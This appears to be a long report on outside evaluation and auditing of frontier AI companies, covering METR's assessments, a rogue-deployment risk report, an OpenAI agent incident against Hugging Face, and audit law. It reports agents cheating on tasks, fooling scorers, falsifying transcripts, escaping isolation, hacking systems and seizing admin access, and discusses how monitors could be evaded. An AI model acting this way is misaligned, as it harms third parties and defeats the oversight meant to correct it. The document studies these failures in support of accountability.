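Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a drawback. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempts as failures may make it look too weak. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval runs to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

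It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well have been right, but it rested partly on the developer's own figures, which an outside evaluation is supposed to check.

METR had better access than most outsiders. OpenAI let it use the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's unedited written reasoning. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company, some of which involved the model trying to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer of them, since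 that model might have become better at avoiding detection.

METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It adds that no traditional evaluation before release can establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

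## Outside assessment inside four AI companies: METR's Frontier Risk Report

AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so an evaluation timed to a public release can miss that use. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit METR examine their internal use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

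METR called the exercise a pilot assessment. It was not quite an audit, because it had no standard for a company to pass or fail, but METR saw far more of the companies' internal evidence than most outside testers do.

### Examining a company instead of a model

METR had the idea at least several months earlier. Its *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public report on the industry. Tests of a model can't establish whether an agent would get away with misbehaving, because that also depends on the company. Suppose two companies run the same model. One restricts what its agents can do and investigates every alert, while the other gives agents all the permissions its engineers have and never reads the logs. The model would get the same test results at both, but the risk would be much higher at the second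 company.

The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report, which runs to more than 300 pages according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

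### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence as a detective might, asking whether agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

The evidence suggests a fairly mundane motive, since agents often cheat when a task is very hard. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task, once the task was hard enough. In another case, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It noted that the scorer would check only its output, then used a free AI model it found online instead. An agent short of computing power could likewise start a rogue deployment to finish its task. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme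 action to gain long-term power.

Agents also had some opportunity. They often work with the same permissions as the employee who started them. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that the systems varied in quality and could fail. An agent could therefore obtain roughly as much computing power as its user could, and hide this from casual inspection.

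Agents lacked the means to keep a larger deployment going. They could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided they could easily check their progress. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to survive an investigation. David Rein, a METR researcher, compiled 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 strategies, it would be hard to distinguish a model that was right 60% of the time from one that was guessing, so the result is evidence only against strong ability.

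METR concluded only that agents "plausibly" had what they needed to start a rogue deployment, and it did not report finding one. 80,000 Hours, which helps people choose careers and has a podcast about global risks, made the claim stronger in its summary by dropping "plausibly" and writing that models could do this in pursuit of "their own independent goals". METR's evidence fits better with agents that break rules to complete the tasks people gave them.

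The conclusion also applies only to the agents the four companies were using in February and March, so the reassuring part of it was almost nine months old by December. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

### What METR tested and what it took on trust

METR combined its own tests with public documents, such as system cards, and with information that only the companies could supply.

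| Question | METR's own tests | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's; eight open-ended tasks, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure | How staff used AI agents |
| Motive | Cheating on METR's tasks | Incidents they had seen; how they trained their models; their own experiments on misbehaviour |
| Opportunity | Four benchmarks without written reasoning; experiments on how misleading such reasoning can be; a test of Anthropic's monitoring from the inside | How they designed their models; how they monitored agents; whether they had trained the written reasoning to look readable |

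The judgement about opportunity depended most on trusting the companies. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, but this helps only if the model needs to write out its plans in order to do something difficult. METR tested part of this by measuring how well the models performed without written reasoning. It also used information from the companies about the models' internal design, which made long chains of reasoning impossible unless the model wrote them down. And it accepted the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Prompting a model can't confirm either point. If a company was mistaken about either, its monitoring may have been weaker than METR thought.

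METR tested monitoring from the inside only at Anthropic, where Rein spent three weeks in an exercise that an employee had initiated separately from the pilot. He found weaknesses but estimated that a model working against the company would be caught within days, or weeks at most. For Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR relied on what the companies told it about their systems, so the weaknesses Rein found do not show that Anthropic was less secure than the other three.

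METR also gave some weight to the absence of known attempts to gain long-term power. This absence is reassuring only if companies look hard for such attempts and report them. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

### What the companies could remove

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. (The improvement did not extend to all of METR's work. A month later, OpenAI still had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.)

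Each company could, however, redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR itself decided what counted as important. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

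A company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and withdrawn, the public report could look exactly as it does now. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it admits this affected the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it objected only to redactions it thought fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a customer or regulator can't easily learn which of the four had the weakest safeguards. According to its website, METR also uses model access and tokens (the units in which companies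 meter model use) from AI companies in its research.

METR's own rules impose further limits. In a confidentiality policy that it has partly published, METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and to avoid blanket statements about them. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal a secret. Companies would probably share little with an organisation without such rules, but the rules also make readers unlikely to learn informally what a report leaves out.

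METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Nearly all these constraints would tend to make the companies look better, so the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible than it would be from an evaluator with a reason to exaggerate. More caution is needed about the finding that agents could not sustain a larger deployment, because missing information could have weakened it.

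### Checking a company's own argument

METR's earlier work with Anthropic was narrower. Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage the company or its customers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

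The company's argument covered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It rested mainly on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses whether the evidence supported each claim in Anthropic's report. METR read an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the internal review and other company documents. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training and that METR knew of every unusual feature that might make the model more dangerous. METR published the checklist but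 could not publish Anthropic's answers.

To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is weak evidence that the answers were correct, especially since an employee may hold the same mistaken belief as the person who filled in the checklist.

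METR learned more when it asked for details. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating content out of that reasoning. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The case shows that an answer given in good faith can be wrong, which matters for the 2026 pilot because the companies in it gave METR assurances on much the same subject. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had effectively used for Opus 4 than for earlier models.

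METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals "instinctually", without writing anything down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR was also unimpressed by the games in which auditors had found a hidden objective in one of Anthropic's models. It thought the planted behaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch something subtler. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After revisions to both documents, the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, and METR thought none of them would change the conclusion.

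Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found that they were small, that Anthropic had marked each one in the text, and that they protected commercial secrets or information that people could misuse. Readers of the sabotage report thus had an outsider's assurance that nothing else was missing, which readers of the Frontier Risk Report did not get. However, a nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, though Anthropic made no changes.

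A written argument gives reviewers definite claims to test, and the company can correct mistakes before publication. But the company chooses the question and the evidence, and reviewers working through its argument may never consider a danger it overlooked. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question, ran its own tests and could use evidence from one company to interpret what it heard from another.

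A review can also need updating when the company revises its argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report has a section on the risks of automating AI research, and METR (2026) published two versions of its review of that section. The second version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised to update the review again if the actual changes materially affected its opinions.

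### More access and more redactions

The terms of outside assessment kept changing during 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that the company had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

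By then, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see that information and share their evidence and conclusions.

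METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. This time METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The report included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

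On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a serious disagreement, and outsiders will have trouble judging which side is right without the underlying data.

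Cotra, who led the Frontier Risk Report with Hjalmar Wijk, has argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell a careful investigation from a poor one, and companies can more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. By this standard, the November assessment improved on the pilot by giving readers a better account of what was missing, but they still had to rely on METR's judgement.

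### Fixes that nobody has checked

METR's findings can become outdated when a company fixes the problems METR found, and readers then have only the company's word that the fixes worked. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that a later exercise found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked. OpenAI may well be right, but after Gender Shades, the outside researchers repeated their test and found a much higher error rate in IBM's updated program than IBM had reported. An agreement for an outside assessment should therefore include a return visit, so that the evaluators can repeat the tests that exposed the problems and look for new problems the fixes may have caused.

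## An outside investigation after an incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents running on two of the models escaped their isolated test environment. Without being told to, the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI worked out on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

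METR's earlier pilot had examined what agents inside AI companies might do, and this incident provided a real case to study. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine how the agents had behaved. The outside investigators and OpenAI published separate reports on August 26, so readers can compare the company's account of its own failure with an outside one.

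### What OpenAI agreed to

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They also couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

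OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records the investigators read came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the incident.

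Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and METR found that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But the agreement barred METR from asking how OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way, so its report could assign some responsibility to the test but none to the training. OpenAI said in its own account that training had reinforced similar cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had publicly called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR then agreed to an investigation that excluded training, a likely root cause.

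OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. Unlike the report on the pilot, the public report marks many of the redactions where they occur. METR also changed its emphasis and tone in places after feedback from OpenAI, but says it stands by its conclusions.

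### How the investigators got the missing records

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

To find out how much was missing from the transcripts, the investigators used a second record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the transcripts for three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts,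 selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these.

With this larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the action that produced them, and another 6 to a particular agent. Even allowing for sampling error, agents missing from the set are unlikely to have written more than about 5% of the messages. This is one of the best parts of the investigation, because the investigators did not have to take the company's word that it had handed over the relevant files. It also changed the findings, since they discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

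### What each report covered

OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long and the outside report is 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The two reports overlap less than readers might expect.

| Subject | OpenAI's report | Outside report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 |
| Agents' reasoning and cooperation | Summarised | Main subject, with quotations |
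| Technical steps of the break-in | Detailed | Brief, relying partly on OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Warnings that staff missed | Covered | Out of scope |
| Agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems | Covered | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's response and planned fixes | Covered | Out of scope |

The outside investigators added figures for how many agents were involved. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The first figure is more reliable because it comes mainly from a text search, while the second depends on an AI model's judgement of what each agent was doing.

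The outside report also corrected the story of why the agents did it. Early accounts said they wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It named the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30. They had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both motives, but still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. The difference matters for prevention, since locking away the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. (The agents' efforts were also pointless.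 OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat.)

Both OpenAI's technical report and its summary drew criticism. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes the technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning, although OpenAI's shorter public post does quote some. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents. METR does give the substance of the prompt, in which OpenAI told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail.

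Yet OpenAI itself disclosed the facts most damaging to it. In late May, an internal team had seen agents sending unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI's technical report adds that a security alert on June 27 led staff to the hacking test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the public post says they "should have".

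Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings. The outside investigators could not have reported them first, because their agreement excluded the company's safeguards and its response. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting its mistakes, but no outsider has said whether it reported all of them. METR did not see the company's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

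### When the agents have altered the record

Auditors usually treat a computer's logs as stronger evidence than an employee's memory. If an auditor checks whether the developer with the biological weapons policy ran its tests, the test logs may be enough to answer the question. But relying on them assumes that the model could not change the logs.

At OpenAI, some agents could make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

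The true number is probably higher than 96, since the AI model that searched for altered transcripts missed at least one that the investigators knew about. METR also acknowledges that better falsification would be harder to detect. It argues that if agents had managed something ambitious, the record should also contain some half-successful attempts, and it found none. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if the search missed even some of the crude cases.

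The message collection has a similar problem. Agents gained administrator control of the system that stored it around July 13, and OpenAI didn't copy it until July 20, so the agents could probably have deleted or edited messages in between. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, because it saw no successful deletions in the transcripts and the agents had little reason to try. But METR's transcripts cover little of what the agents did after they gained control.

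The records also had unintentional gaps. Technical resets had erased records of some activity, and some transcripts seemed to end early. OpenAI could not supply the time of each action, so the investigators estimated most times from moments when an agent happened to look up the date.

An auditor can reduce these problems by comparing records that different parties keep. Tracing messages to transcripts was one such comparison. Another used Hugging Face's own records, which, like the transcripts, show that the agents lost access on July 13. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in its investigation, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. An agent would have to alter both companies' records consistently to fool such a check. However, no other company held a second copy of the records of events inside OpenAI.

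### An AI model as the main reader

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens. If the average were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one transcript would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They used it to search the whole collection for a dozen kinds of behaviour, then read selected passages themselves. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could not check in full either.

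Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to favor the agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, Sol suggested that the first may have been too harsh, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

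METR found no specific evidence that Sol had lied, but it can't rule it out. The human checks offer limited protection because Sol usually chose the passages that people read, and it would not have passed on deception it overlooked. The more reassuring findings, especially that agents rarely tried to deceive people, are therefore among the least certain. The finding that many agents knew the attack was outside their task is better supported, because it rests on quotations that Sol would have been unlikely to produce if it were biased.

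*Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the investigation tested the hope that people can use AI to defend themselves against AI, and that the result fell short. METR, whose verdict is more mixed, thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

Investigators could improve on this method without reading everything. They could read a random sample of passages before seeing the model's verdicts, then measure how often the model missed something. They could also have another developer's model read the same material and examine where the two disagree. To protect OpenAI's secrets, they could choose a model with publicly available weights and run it on OpenAI's premises.

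### The week that outsiders did not examine

The investigation covered events only through July 13, so it left out what happened on July 19, when the agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers and obtained credentials for other internal services. OpenAI says it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That date makes sense for an investigation of the harm to Hugging Face. But the later events are arguably more serious for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because a company needs its own systems to watch its agents and shut them down.

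OpenAI describes these events in its technical report and says they did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face or affect customers' data. No outside report confirms or disputes this. Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, by a member of the campaign group Public Citizen, says the public needs to know what happened after Hugging Face expelled the agents and before OpenAI noticed them. METR's agreement excluded almost exactly this period.

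In MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition asks for an independent federal investigation with outside auditors. Common Dreams reports that two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI also called for a deeper inquiry. Its summary says the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's staff, which goes further than METR's evidence that they tried to fool automated systems.

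OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has promised stricter isolation, closer monitoring and faster shutdowns. It says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, and it doesn't say whether the system behind this claim included those improvements. If it did, the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different kind of attack. The outside investigators had no mandate to test the claim.

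The investigators nevertheless call the investigation an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them transcripts with the models' full reasoning, and twice invited them back. It also confirmed through its own analysis that its first selection had been badly incomplete, which a company trying to hide the facts would be unlikely to do. But METR admits it knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced its drafting and redactions, so its praise may be partly meant to encourage those companies.

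### What an air-accident investigator could demand

After a plane crash in the United States, outsiders investigate whether or not the airline agrees. Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, according to NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*. The board's job is to determine the probable cause (NTSB, *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Request*, 2024). *Chapter 11* of the federal transportation code lets it hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence. When the board sets up a special inquiry, the law bars the inquiry's public members from having a financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident.

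METR had none of these powers. It could investigate because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI could refuse a request for data or decline to invite it next time. An investigator with the board's powers could have followed the agents past July 13, questioned the staff who let the test continue in June, and asked how training had contributed. It would not have needed to worry that it might lose access to the next incident by writing a critical report.

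Legal powers would not have solved every problem. A subpoena can force a company to hand over its transcripts, but investigators would still need to find out whether an agent had altered them, and the transcripts could be too long for people to read. Aircraft carry protected recorders designed to preserve evidence after a crash, whereas OpenAI's agents could tamper with some records of their own actions. To give investigators a comparable record, an AI company would have to copy the record of each agent's actions, in real time, to a system the agents cannot reach.

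Voluntary access allows a faster investigation. The outside report appeared six weeks after the attack, while official accident investigations often take a year or more. In that time, an AI company may replace the models involved several times. A public body could publish early findings and continue its inquiry, but it would need staff who understand the models and enough computing power to search their records. Without these, it could demand large amounts of evidence but would still depend on the company to explain it.

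## Annual audits of frontier developers: a proposal, state laws and a White House accord

METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's agents because OpenAI invited them after an incident. Annual audits would have outsiders examine every leading developer, whether or not there had been an incident. During 2026 the idea went from a research proposal to a law in one American state and a pledge to the White House. The law's first audits are due in 2028. The pledge commits six companies to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

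### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues made a detailed case for such audits in January 2026. Several of the paper's 48 authors have a stake in the proposal because they work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that might do some of the auditing.

The paper argues that an auditor can be right about one model and still wrong about the company. At the developer with the biological weapons policy, this could happen in four ways:

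- The auditor tests the public chatbot, while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards.
- The auditor tests one set-up, and engineers later relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool.
- The model refuses dangerous requests in an ordinary chat, but helps with them when other software breaks the work into a long chain of small steps.
- The public product is well defended but the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without any safeguards.

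None of these auditors would have reported anything false. To avoid such mistakes, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If a company can account for only 80% of the computing power it used, the auditor can ask about the rest.

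The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit that takes three weeks can't support the same confidence as one that takes three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and want every audit report to state the audit's level.

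| Level | Typical length | Access | Confidence | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including written reasoning; some internal information | No glaring problems in what the auditor checked, relying heavily on the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across the company | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
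| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Conclusions are very likely true | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Conclusions hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

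Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the named officer approved the weapons tests. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the approval and ask about it. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the tests and interview the people who ran them. At AAL-3, the auditor would follow the decision as the officer made it. At AAL-4, the auditor would also allow for the possibility that the officer was lying and the logs were false.

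The level describes the auditor's confidence in the findings, whether they are good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, very loosely, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million dollars a year. Neither of the top two was feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

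METR's Frontier Risk Report, which appeared four months later, falls between the first two levels. METR examined how four companies used and monitored their internal models, a broader scope than an AAL-1 audit of a single system. But the work was brief and depended partly on assurances METR could not check, so the confidence it provides is closer to AAL-1.

The scale defines its top levels by how well auditors could detect deception by the company. It may also need to cover records altered by AI agents, as some were in the Hugging Face incident.

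### The European precedent

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay an independent auditor to check whether it meets its duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and the fee can't depend on the result. If the opinion is less than fully positive, the platform has a month to set out its response. It must publish the audit report but may remove confidential material, and the European Commission receives the complete version.

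The first reports came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. Because the Act leaves words such as "timely" undefined, auditors often had to rely on the platforms' own interpretations of their duties. An auditor of a frontier developer has less outside guidance, since the developer usually writes the safety policy as well as interpreting it.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

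On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that makes Illinois the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The text of the law, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers a developer that meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
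- It and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave bad answers to thousands of suicidal people would not meet this definition, because each case would be a separate incident. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at such harms too.

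From January 1, 2028, each covered developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The audits begin on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first meets the conditions if that is later. Every year, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

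The lead auditor has to sign the results. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that requiring signatures improved financial audits.

The main weakness is that the Act doesn't say where the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should be. Developers must describe how they set them, but a developer could choose lenient ones and still pass. The framework is public, and the company must publish a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change, which provides some protection. Failing to follow the framework is also itself a violation.

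The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. European law is stricter on this point because it expressly restricts the other work an auditor can do for the platform.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act has no provisions on interviewing staff or testing models, so an auditor may have to negotiate for both. Without them, it would be hard for an audit to go beyond AAL-1.

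Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law. It must also explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can. Readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report did not get such explanations.

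If state officials ask for the report, however, the developer may still give them the redacted version, whereas the European Commission receives unredacted reports. Another part of the Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to sometimes obtain them.

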